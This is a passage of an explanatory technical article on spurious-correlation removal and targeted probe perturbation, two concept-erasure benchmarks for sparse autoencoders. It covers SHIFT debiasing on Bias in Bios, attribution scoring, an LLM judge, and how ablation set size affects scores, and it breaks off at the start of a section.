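# Spurious-correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation: two concept-erasure tests for sparse autoencoders

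## Sparse autoencoders, probes and what it means to erase a concept

Spurious-correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) are two automated tests of sparse autoencoders, the networks that interpretability researchers use to split a language model's internal state into parts a person can name. In both tests, the tester picks a concept such as gender or a profession, switches off the parts of the autoencoder most closely tied to it, and measures how the accuracy of simple classifiers changes. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the tests in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, and both were later added to SAEBench, the field's standard evaluation suite. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both tests fail several basic checks at their usual settings and advised researchers to stop grading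 autoencoders with them.

### Activations and the autoencoder

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector $x$, a long list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers rarely mean anything alone. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts from the widely held hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, the directions overlap slightly, so a model can represent far more concepts than the vector has entries, but nobody can read the concepts off the individual entries.

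A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions without labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form as an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix $W_E$, adds an offset $b_E$, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU function). Each entry $h_i$ of the result is the activation value of one latent. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector. Column $i$ of $W_D$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of latent $i$, so the second equation amounts to

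$$\hat{x} = b_D + \sum_i h_i d_i,$$

a weighted sum of directions in which most of the weights are zero.

An SAE's width is its number of latents. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and some in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, have about a million. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, typically between 20 and 200 in published work. Its reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the output does not reproduce.

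Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term penalizes the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents, but neither version includes a term for any concept.

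### Probes and zero ablation

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one labelled concept. It has a weight vector $p$ and an offset $c$, and it predicts that the concept is present when $p \cdot x + c$ is above zero. Since the SAE represents the activation $x$ as a sum, the probe's score is also a sum, in which each latent contributes its activation value times $p \cdot d_i$, the overlap between its decoder direction $d_i$ and the probe.

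Suppose a probe detects biographies of nurses, and three latents are active on a given biography. The numbers here are invented.

| Latent | Activation value | Overlap with probe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| hospital words | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| female pronouns | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| past tense | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| everything else (offsets, reconstruction error) | | | −1.5 |

The total is 1.1, so the probe answers "nurse". Zero ablation means setting chosen latents to zero and leaving everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error. Setting the hospital latent to zero lowers the score to −0.9 and flips the answer. Setting the pronoun latent to zero lowers it only to 0.5, so the answer stays the same, even though the probe relied slightly on gender. In SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues add the original error back after the ablation so that any change in the score comes from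 the chosen latents alone.

### Why reconstruction and sparsity are not enough

Most papers that propose a new kind of SAE compare it with older ones on sparsity and fidelity. For sparsity they report L0. For fidelity a common choice is loss recovered, which depends on how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's output takes the place of the real activation:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

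Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when the whole activation is set to zero. A value of 1 means the replacement did not increase the loss.

An SAE can score very well on both sparsity and fidelity and still explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited width with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would be a lookup table with one latent per activation, and a reader would learn no more from it than from the raw vectors. They therefore treat the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

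Ordinary SAEs depart from human concepts in less extreme ways, two of which matter below. The first is feature splitting, where one concept splits into several narrower latents, usually as the SAE gets wider. A small SAE might have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. In a Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for tokens that start with the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. They don't consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and a finer division is more useful for some purposes.

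Feature absorption is harder to spot. It occurs when a general latent doesn't fire on some cases because a more specific latent carries the general concept there. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S, and does so fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). It doesn't fire on the word "short". A latent for that word fires instead, and its decoder direction includes a component of "starts with S". When the researchers removed that component, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, so the component was carrying the first-letter information that the general latent usually carries.

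The sparsity penalty produces absorption whenever one concept implies another. Consider two features with perpendicular directions of length 1, where the specific feature never occurs without the general one. An SAE with one clean latent for each must fire both on "short", and their activations add up to 2. If the specific latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, the SAE can reconstruct the input just as well by firing that latent alone, at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This second solution has a lower training loss but is harder to interpret. To check this, Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four exactly when the features were independent. When one feature could fire only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two. The researchers also found absorption in all of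 the hundreds of SAEs they tested on a real language model, and changing width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

So a better score on the training objective can come with worse latents. One remedy is to score latents by having a second language model describe each one and then predict where it will fire, but Karvonen and colleagues note that these scores often fail to separate one SAE design from another. They also measure only whether a latent has a describable pattern, not whether the SAE has a latent for a particular concept. Comparing latents with the model's true features would be more direct, but as Chanin points out, nobody knows what those features are in a real language model.

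Researchers therefore turned to concepts that people have already labelled, such as the profession and gender attached to a biography, or the product category of a review. These labels let them look for where the SAE represents a known concept. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged two limitations of this approach when they proposed SCR and TPP. It assumes that the model represents the concept in roughly the way people do, and it examines only the latents relevant to the labelled concepts, which leaves many latents in a dictionary of 65,000 untested.

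### Completeness and isolation

SCR and TPP test for two properties, neither of which guarantees the other: completeness, meaning that a small set of latents captures the whole concept, and isolation, meaning that different latents carry different concepts.

An SAE could have one latent that fires equally strongly on biographies of women and on any biography that mentions a hospital, and no other latent related to gender. Gender would then be complete, because zeroing that latent would remove every trace of it, but not isolated, because zeroing the latent would also remove much of what a probe for nurses depends on.

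An SAE could have 300 latents for gender, each responding only to one first name or title. Gender would be well isolated, since deleting any of these latents would leave information about professions intact. But if a tester deleted the ten most important ones, 290 would remain, and a gender probe may be almost as accurate as before. Completeness would therefore fail, at least for any set of latents small enough for a person to inspect.

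Feature splitting tends to produce the second case. Absorption can damage both properties at once. For example, deleting the "starts with S" latent leaves the concept intact in the word "short", and deleting the "short" latent also removes some of "starts with S".

Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation for these tests because it is a strict test of how completely a few latents capture a concept. Deleting those latents removes the concept only if little of it is represented elsewhere. Other methods set a few latents to unusual values and check whether the model's behaviour changes, which can succeed even when those latents hold only a small part of the concept.

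### Concept erasure before sparse autoencoders

Work on removing a concept from a model's vectors began with bias in word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took the vector differences within ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", found the main direction they shared, and set the component along it to zero in words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". Removing one hand-picked direction turned out not to be enough. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects the vectors so that this classifier becomes useless, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased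 words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the loop with a formula. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector, and derived the edit that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change to the data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no concept this edit removes at most one direction (after a rescaling that evens out the variance), but still uses LEACE as its main eraser.

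Someone who only wants to remove gender from a set of activations has little reason to use an SAE. LEACE provably prevents every linear classifier from recovering the concept, whereas SCR and TPP measure how deleting latents affects probes trained beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues said they were not trying to improve on the best erasure methods. They used erasure to evaluate the SAE, because the success of deleting latents depends on how the SAE distributes the concept over them. LEACE computes its edit from the labels and activations alone, so its success is not evidence about the quality of an SAE.

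### SAEBench

SAEBench includes the two tests and six others. Karvonen and colleagues released it with more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on two language models, so that researchers could compare designs on equal terms. They chose not to merge the eight metrics into one score because the metrics differ in scale and noise level and because users want different things from an SAE.

| Capability | Metric | What it measures |
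|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe restricted to a few latents |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How far other latents stand in for a concept's main latents |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Accuracy of a language model at predicting, from a description, where a latent fires |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Next-token prediction with the SAE's output substituted |
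| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Loss of hazardous biology knowledge with other knowledge intact |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Changing one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others |
| Disentanglement | SCR | Removal of an unwanted cue from a biased probe |
| Disentanglement | TPP | Damage to one class's probe compared with the rest |

Spurious-correlation removal (SCR) is the disentanglement metric most directly based on SHIFT, an earlier debiasing method. The tester trains a probe on data where two attributes always coincide, such as profession and gender, then ablates the latents for the unwanted attribute. SCR measures how much this closes the accuracy gap that the coincidence caused. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), another disentanglement metric, doesn't require attributes to coincide. The tester trains a probe for each of several classes and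 ablates the latents most important to one of them. The TPP score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes.

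## The debiasing method behind both tests

SCR and TPP are both based on SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for stopping a classifier from relying on a cue its designer did not intend. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with an experiment on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They repeated the experiment on the larger Gemma-2-2B in the conference version of the paper (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025).

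Most methods for removing an unwanted cue need labelled examples in which the cue would predict the wrong label, such as biographies of male nurses. Sometimes no such examples are available, for instance when each class comes from a different source and its examples carry traces of that source. SHIFT instead has a person inspect the latents that most influence the classifier and delete those they judge irrelevant to the task. The person doesn't need to know beforehand what the unwanted cue is.

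### A classifier that learns gender

Marks and colleagues tested the method on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. It comes with labels for each person's profession and gender. From it they built two sets:

- The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly.
- The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

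They ran the ambiguous biographies through the language model, averaged the activations at one layer over all tokens, and trained a linear probe to tell professors from nurses. This probe is biased because nothing in its training data distinguishes the two attributes. They then tested it on the balanced set. For Pythia, they chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out ambiguous data. For Gemma, many layers did equally well, so they used the balanced set for this one choice and picked layer 22, where the biased probe generalized worst. This gave the Gemma experiment more room for improvement than an arbitrary layer would have.

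The Pythia probe named the right profession for 61.9% of the balanced biographies. When the researchers scored the same answers against gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, it was right 87.4% of the time. The two figures together show where the errors lie. Let $a$ be the probe's profession accuracy on the half of the balanced set where gender and profession point the same way, and $b$ its accuracy on the half where they conflict. Then

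$$\text{profession} = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2},$$

which gives $a \approx 99\%$ and $b \approx 25\%$. The probe was almost never wrong about male professors and female nurses, and wrong about three times in four on everyone else.

### Finding, judging and deleting the latents

The first step of SHIFT is to find the latents that influence the probe. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues used 16 SAEs, one on the token embeddings and three in each of the first five layers, with roughly half a million latents in total. They defined a latent's effect on a biography $x$ with correct label $y$ as the change in the classifier's loss when the latent is set to zero:

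$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid h_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, so a large positive effect means that deleting the latent greatly lowers this probability. Running the model once per latent would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between zero and the latent's actual value. They summed each latent's effect over the tokens of a biography, averaged these sums over biographies, and kept the latents whose average exceeded a threshold. This left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

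In the second step, the researchers judged whether each latent was relevant to profession. They looked at the passages of general web text that activated it most and at the output tokens it affected most. One latent fired on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for deletion. They kept another that fired on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents irrelevant to profession. This step used extra text but no extra labels.

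They then set the irrelevant latents to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear probe on the same ambiguous biographies, using activations from the model with those latents set to zero. They did not change the language model.

### Results

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several alternatives on the balanced set. Concept bottleneck probing, which needs no SAE, scores each biography's similarity to 20 hand-picked keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those 20 scores. The random baseline zeroes as many latents as SHIFT does, but chooses them at random. The two "skylines" choose the 55 latents or neurons (43 for Gemma) that contribute most to gender accuracy, using labels from the balanced set that SHIFT does not use. The oracle probe is trained on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations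 of gender and profession. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biased probe | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Random latents | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
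| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle probe | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

On Pythia, deleting 55 latents brought gender accuracy close to the 50% expected by chance and raised profession accuracy by almost 27 points. Retraining closed the remaining gap to the oracle probe. The retrained probe was trained only on the ambiguous biographies, where gender perfectly predicted profession, yet its gender accuracy stayed at 52.0%. Any gender information that survived the ablation must have been harder for a linear probe to use than profession.

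SHIFT worked less cleanly on Gemma. Without retraining, it reached 76.0% profession accuracy, well behind the 90.2% of concept bottleneck probing. Gender accuracy did fall to chance, but by the arithmetic above, accuracy on the easy half of the balanced set also fell, from nearly 100% to about 78%. The deleted latents evidently also carried information the probe used to predict profession. Retraining the probe restored the lost accuracy. SCR has no retraining step, so its scores correspond to the plain SHIFT row and reflect this kind of loss.

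The random baseline is a weaker control than it looks, because fewer than half of the latents in each of the Pythia SAEs fired even once on a batch of 512 tokens, so a random choice of 55 consists mostly of latents that were inactive anyway. The neuron skyline is more informative. Even with balanced labels, deleting neurons raised Pythia's profession accuracy only to 75.5%, and on Gemma it made the probe worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in gender were also useful for profession, which is a failure of isolation as described in the previous section. They had also planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons, but abandoned this because they could interpret almost none of them. Human raters gave the 30 most influential latents for this task an average interpretability of 81.5 out of 100, against 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons.

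The feature skyline matters most for later work because it replaces human judgement with labels. On Pythia, the two methods tied on profession accuracy, and human selection did better on the worst group. On Gemma, label-based selection did better by 4.8 points. Unlike a typical skyline, this one isn't an upper limit, because it picks latents by their effect on gender accuracy rather than by how much removing them improves profession accuracy.

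### Replacing the person with a language model

SHIFT is hard to use for comparing SAEs because a person has to read the latents. Reading 67 latents once is feasible, but comparing 200 SAEs at 50 latents each would mean reading up to 10,000. Marks and colleagues also warn that different annotators may label the same latent differently. Karvonen and colleagues therefore automated the procedure. They used one SAE at one layer, ranked its latents by an attribution score computed from the probe's weights, and had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the judging.

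For each latent, the judge receives the five passages that activate it most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five output tokens it promotes most. It also receives four worked examples. It summarizes the passages and the tokens in a sentence each, discusses the decision briefly, and then rates the latent's relation to every concept on a list:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most passages and promoted tokens clearly relate to the concept |
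| 3 | About half of them do |
| 2 | Some passages relate directly, and others distantly |
| 1 | No passage relates directly, but single tokens belong to the same general domain |
| 0 | Nothing relates to the concept, even distantly |

In the SCR setting, Karvonen and colleagues take the latents that most influence the biased probe and delete those the judge considers unrelated to the wanted concept, as a human annotator would in SHIFT. They found that the judge often gave related latents a 0, so they counted any score of 1 or more as related. A wrong 0 is harmful because a profession latent scored 0 for profession is marked for deletion.

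To check the judge, Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where the judge's ratings differed from theirs. After the revisions, Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, and the researchers considered anything above 0.4 reasonable. Agreement was modest, particularly for gender, the attribute that the original experiment set out to remove. The figures may also overstate agreement somewhat, since the researchers do not report results on examples that weren't used to revise the prompt.

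The judge also applies a loose standard. One worked example in its prompt gives a latent that fires on words about radio and television a rating of 4 for "filmmaker". Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is lower than in ordinary automated interpretability, since the judge only decides whether a latent is related to a concept.

### Doing without the judge

Karvonen and colleagues also proposed a version of SCR without a judge. The tester trains a second probe to predict the unwanted attribute, such as gender, and deletes the latents with the highest attribution to that probe. They note that this corresponds to the feature skyline. This version loses SHIFT's main advantage, because the tester needs gender labels and must know in advance that gender is the problem. That matters little in an evaluation, because the dataset already has those labels and nobody is trying to debias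 a real classifier.

Across SAEs, scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. Karvonen and colleagues found that the judge rated most of the latents selected using the gender probe as interpretable, especially in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 100. Without the judge, either test takes seconds once the activations are stored, so a researcher can run it repeatedly while training an SAE. Removing the judge also prevents a commercial model's errors from affecting the score.

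The correlation of 0.81 between the two versions means that one accounts for only about two thirds of the variance in the other. That is enough to separate good SAEs from bad ones but may not be enough to rank two with similar scores. Dropping the judge also removes the only step that checks whether a person could make sense of the deleted latents. A latent that happens to align with the gender probe counts in full, even if the passages that activate it most have nothing in common.

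Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained SAE with random weights scored relatively well on TPP without the judge. About 9,000 of its latents were active on a typical token, far more than the 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B's activation vector. They attribute the score to this density, and the versions with and without the judge began to agree once training had made the SAE sparser. The faster version without the judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for the other when testing SAEs of ordinary sparsity, but it can give a relatively high score to a dense, untrained SAE.

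### One autoencoder instead of sixteen

Using a single SAE did not worsen the results in the original experiment. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the professor and nurse task on Pythia-70M with SAEs at different points in the model.

| SAEs used | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Standard SAEs, embeddings and layers 0–4 (all 16) | 88% |
| Standard SAE, embeddings only | 86% |
| Standard SAEs, layers 0–4 | 84% |
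| Standard SAEs, layers 3–4 | 81% |
| Standard SAEs, output of layers 3–4 only | 79% |
| TopK SAE, output of layer 4 only | 90% |

One TopK SAE, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of latents active instead of using a sparsity penalty, did slightly better than all 16 standard SAEs. The standard SAEs on the outputs of layers 3 and 4 are a better comparison because they are closest to it in position, and they reached only 79%. The embeddings alone gave 86%. At that point the model has only looked up each token separately, so most of the bias on this task must come from individual words such as pronouns and first names. Gender in biographies is therefore an easy concept to delete, and a good result on it is weak evidence about concepts that depend on context.

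### Later versions of SHIFT

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used SHIFT to test SAEs specialized for one subject. They reasoned that a general SAE misses concepts that are rare in general text. Starting from five biographies, they retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text and continued training the Pythia SAEs on it. With the specialized SAEs, profession accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.2% and worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. After they retrained the probe, the advantage on the worst group shrank to half a percentage point (89.5% against 89.0%).

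The 12.5-point gain before retraining may come partly from how the latents were selected. Muhamed and colleagues write that they used the feature skyline, trying between 1 and 200 latents and keeping the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. But their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained through human judgement, and the original feature skyline had a worst-group accuracy of only 62.9%. The comparison may therefore mix two selection methods.

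In a second experiment, which bears more directly on completeness, they cut the general SAEs to an eighth of their width by keeping only the first 4,096 latents. Gender accuracy after SHIFT was then 68.2%, and retraining the probe did not lower it (68.8%). With many of the latents missing, SHIFT could not delete gender through the ones that remained. Training the cut-down SAEs further on the retrieved text lowered gender accuracy to 52.2%.

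*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds influential latents with less compute. It fits a sparse linear classifier directly to the latents of one layer and ranks them by the size of their coefficients, with no gradients through the language model. A person still picks out the latents related to gender, which are then removed. SHIFT turns the remaining latents back into an activation before classifying, but CircuitLasso feeds their values straight to the classifier, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. The figures below are without retraining, and the runtimes exclude the time spent reading latents.

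| Model | Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 258 s |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.8% | 37 s |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 371 s |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 47 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% | 908 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% | 107 s |

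With retraining, both methods exceeded 93% on all three models, and CircuitLasso led by about one point. Yin and colleagues claim only a seven- to eightfold speedup and treat the better accuracy as a side benefit. Their results also confirm the weakness found in the first Gemma experiment. On both Gemma models, concept bottleneck probing reached at least 90% without an SAE, while SHIFT and CircuitLasso fell well short of that until the probe was retrained.

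## Choosing the latents and ablating them

SCR and TPP use different probes and convert accuracies into scores differently. In both tests, the tester ranks every latent by its contribution to a probe, sets the top N latents to zero, and measures the accuracy of an already trained probe on the result.

### The attribution score

Karvonen and colleagues rank latents by an attribution score. For latent $i$ and a probe for concept $c$, it is

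$$I(i, c) = (d_i \cdot p)\,(\bar h_i^{+} - \bar h_i^{-}),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p$ is the probe's weight vector. The terms $\bar h_i^{+}$ and $\bar h_i^{-}$ are the latent's mean activation on examples of the concept and on all other examples.

The first factor, the overlap from the earlier nurse example, is how much one unit of the latent's activation moves the probe's output. The second, the difference in mean activation, filters out latents that fire about equally on both kinds of example, as many very frequent latents do. The product also doesn't depend on scale, so doubling an SAE's activations and halving the length of its decoder directions leaves the scores the same.

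Suppose a probe separates women's biographies from men's and gives a positive output for women. The numbers are invented.

| Latent | Overlap with probe | Mean on women's biographies | Mean on men's biographies | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| female pronouns | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| past tense | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| family words | −0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.60 |

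The past-tense latent is the most active and has the largest overlap, but its score is close to zero because it fires on everyone's biographies. The family latent fires more on women's biographies but pushes the probe's output towards "man", so it narrows the gap between the probe's outputs for women and men.

SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of the score and TPP by the signed value. With N = 2, SCR's rule would pick the pronoun and family latents, while TPP's would pick the pronoun and past-tense latents. Karvonen and colleagues use signed scores in TPP because they only want latents that actively contribute to the targeted class. SCR may use absolute scores because the version without a language-model judge ranks latents with a gender probe but measures the ablation on the biased profession probe. A latent that opposes the gender probe still fires differently for men and women, and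 the biased probe may weight it in the opposite direction. Ablating such a latent can also make the bias worse, if the latent was offsetting some of the biased probe's reliance on gender.

SCR can include latents for men without taking absolute values. A male-pronoun latent with an overlap of −0.5 and a difference of −2.0 has a score of +1.0 because the two minus signs cancel. For the same reason, TPP's formula alone can rank a latent near the top when it fires mainly on other classes and points away from the target. Selecting only latents that fire on the target class would require an extra rule that excludes negative differences.

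These attribution scores are usually approximations, as they were in the original SHIFT experiment. Here the probe is linear and is at the same layer as the SAE, so a dot product gives each latent's exact effect on the probe's output, which the tester can compute from stored activations. Karvonen and colleagues note that a probe at a different layer would require extra forward and backward passes through the model, roughly one set for each class and batch of data.

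### Two descriptions of the same tests

Chanin's audit describes both tests differently from the researchers who designed them.

| Step | Karvonen and colleagues | Chanin |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking latents in SCR | Absolute attribution to a probe for the unwanted attribute | Difference in mean activation between the attribute's two values |
| Ranking latents in TPP | Signed attribution to the target class's probe | Damage to that probe's accuracy when the latent is ablated |
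| Input to TPP's probes | Model activations | SAE latents |

The distinction affects which latents a tester deletes. Ranking latents by activation difference alone would ignore the decoder direction, so a latent could rank high without affecting any probe. Training probes on latents would leave the reconstruction error out of the test.

The available evidence favours the designers' version. In their account of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues again describe attribution scores and probes trained on model activations. *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the page for SAEBench's public code package, lists probe training among the setup steps that testers can reuse for many SAEs, whereas a probe trained on one SAE's latents would be useless for the next. This support is only indirect, because the page describes the whole suite.

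One of Chanin's own checks also supports this. He shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. Accuracy on sparse probing, which trains probes on latents, barely changed (0.858 before and 0.857 after). If TPP's probes were also trained on latents, its score should not have changed either. Instead, at N = 10, it fell from 0.046 to 0.004. Chanin considers this fall well outside the noise, but the intact SAE's score varied by ±0.029 over three random seeds, so the fall is only suggestive evidence.

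The difference in description probably doesn't undermine the audit's results on real language models. Chanin ran the SAEBench evaluations and compared nine of his average scores with the published ones for the same Gemma Scope SAE. Eight agreed to within 0.012, and the ninth, SCR at N = 500, was 0.302 against a published 0.344. This comparison does not cover the separate versions of SCR and TPP that he built for his tests on artificial data.

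### The ablation, step by step

Once the tester has the list of N latents, the procedure for each text is as follows:

1. Encode the activation $x_t$ of each token $t$ to get its latent values $h_t$.
2. Decode these values into $\hat{x}_t$ and store the reconstruction error $\varepsilon_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$.
3. Set the N chosen latents to zero and leave the others as they are.
4. Decode the edited values and add $\varepsilon_t$ back.
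5. Average the resulting vectors over the tokens of the text.
6. Apply the probe with its original weights and offset.

The tester zeroes the latents after encoding the text. This order matters for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of latents active, because if the tester encoded the text again, other latents could replace the deleted ones.

The 2024 paper's formula applies the probe to the SAE's output, with no error term. Adding the error back leaves the attribution scores unchanged, but it means that when no latents are deleted, the probe receives the original activations and has its normal accuracy. Without the error, an SAE that reconstructs poorly could lower the probe's accuracy before the tester deleted any latents.

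Because the decoder is linear, steps 2 to 4 amount to subtracting the chosen latents' contributions from the original activation. Let $A$ be the ablation set and $\bar h_i$ the average activation of latent $i$ over the text. The probe's output then changes by

$$\Delta s = -\sum_{i \in A} \bar h_i \,(d_i \cdot p).$$

Averaging over tokens gives little weight to strong activations that occur on only a few tokens. In a text of 128 tokens, a latent that fires on one token at 12.8 contributes as much as one that fires on every token at 0.1.

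The same equation explains what the attribution score measures. Let $G$ be the probe's average output on the concept's examples minus its average output on the others. Taking the average of $\Delta s$ over each group and subtracting gives

$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{before}} - \sum_{i \in A} I(i, c).$$

So the attribution scores of the deleted latents add up exactly to the reduction in the gap, as long as the tester computes both on the same examples. Deleting the N latents with the highest signed scores therefore reduces the gap at least as much as deleting any other N.

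This result holds when the tester ranks latents with the same probe whose accuracy they measure, as they do for the target class in TPP. In SCR without the judge, the sum in $\Delta s$ uses the biased probe's weights. A latent could have an overlap of 0.6 with the gender probe but only 0.1 with the biased probe. It would then take up a place in the ablation set but change the result very little.

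### How many latents to delete

Nobody has a principled value for N. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues raised it until different SAEs had significantly different scores, and found that larger language models needed a larger N. Their main results on Gemma-2-2B use 50 latents. They called the best choice an open problem because it is unclear how many latents a good SAE should have for a given concept. Their procedure finds an N at which SAEs score differently, but scores can differ for reasons unrelated to quality.

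SAEBench runs the tests with latent sets of several sizes and uses N = 20 for its main results, because the set should be large enough to capture a whole concept and small enough for a person to inspect. The relative performance of SAE designs stays consistent from N = 5 to N = 50 but not at N = 500. Chanin treats N = 10 as the standard setting, so the "canonical" scores in his audit are not SAEBench's main results.

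The difference matters because the score depends heavily on N. Neuronpedia's results page for one Gemma Scope SAE, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists SCR scores of 0.28 at N = 10, 0.37 at N = 20, 0.41 at N = 50 and 0.33 at N = 100. A published score is hard to interpret unless the researchers also state N.

The effect of a fixed N also depends on the size of the SAE. Twenty latents are 0.5% of an SAE with 4,000 latents and 0.03% of one with 65,000. If a smaller SAE represents gender with six latents and a wider one splits it into 60 narrow ones, N = 20 covers the whole concept in the smaller SAE but only a third of it in the wider one. Penalizing the wider SAE for this is reasonable if the aim is to find concepts in sets that a person can read, but less so if each narrow latent is clear and the tester would willingly delete all 60. Someone debiasing a real classifier can adjust N,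 as Muhamed and colleagues did, but a benchmark that tuned N for each SAE would hide how compactly each one represents the concept.

### Disabling a probe and erasing a concept

A large drop in a probe's accuracy does not prove that the concept is gone, because the concept can survive in three ways that follow from the definitions above.

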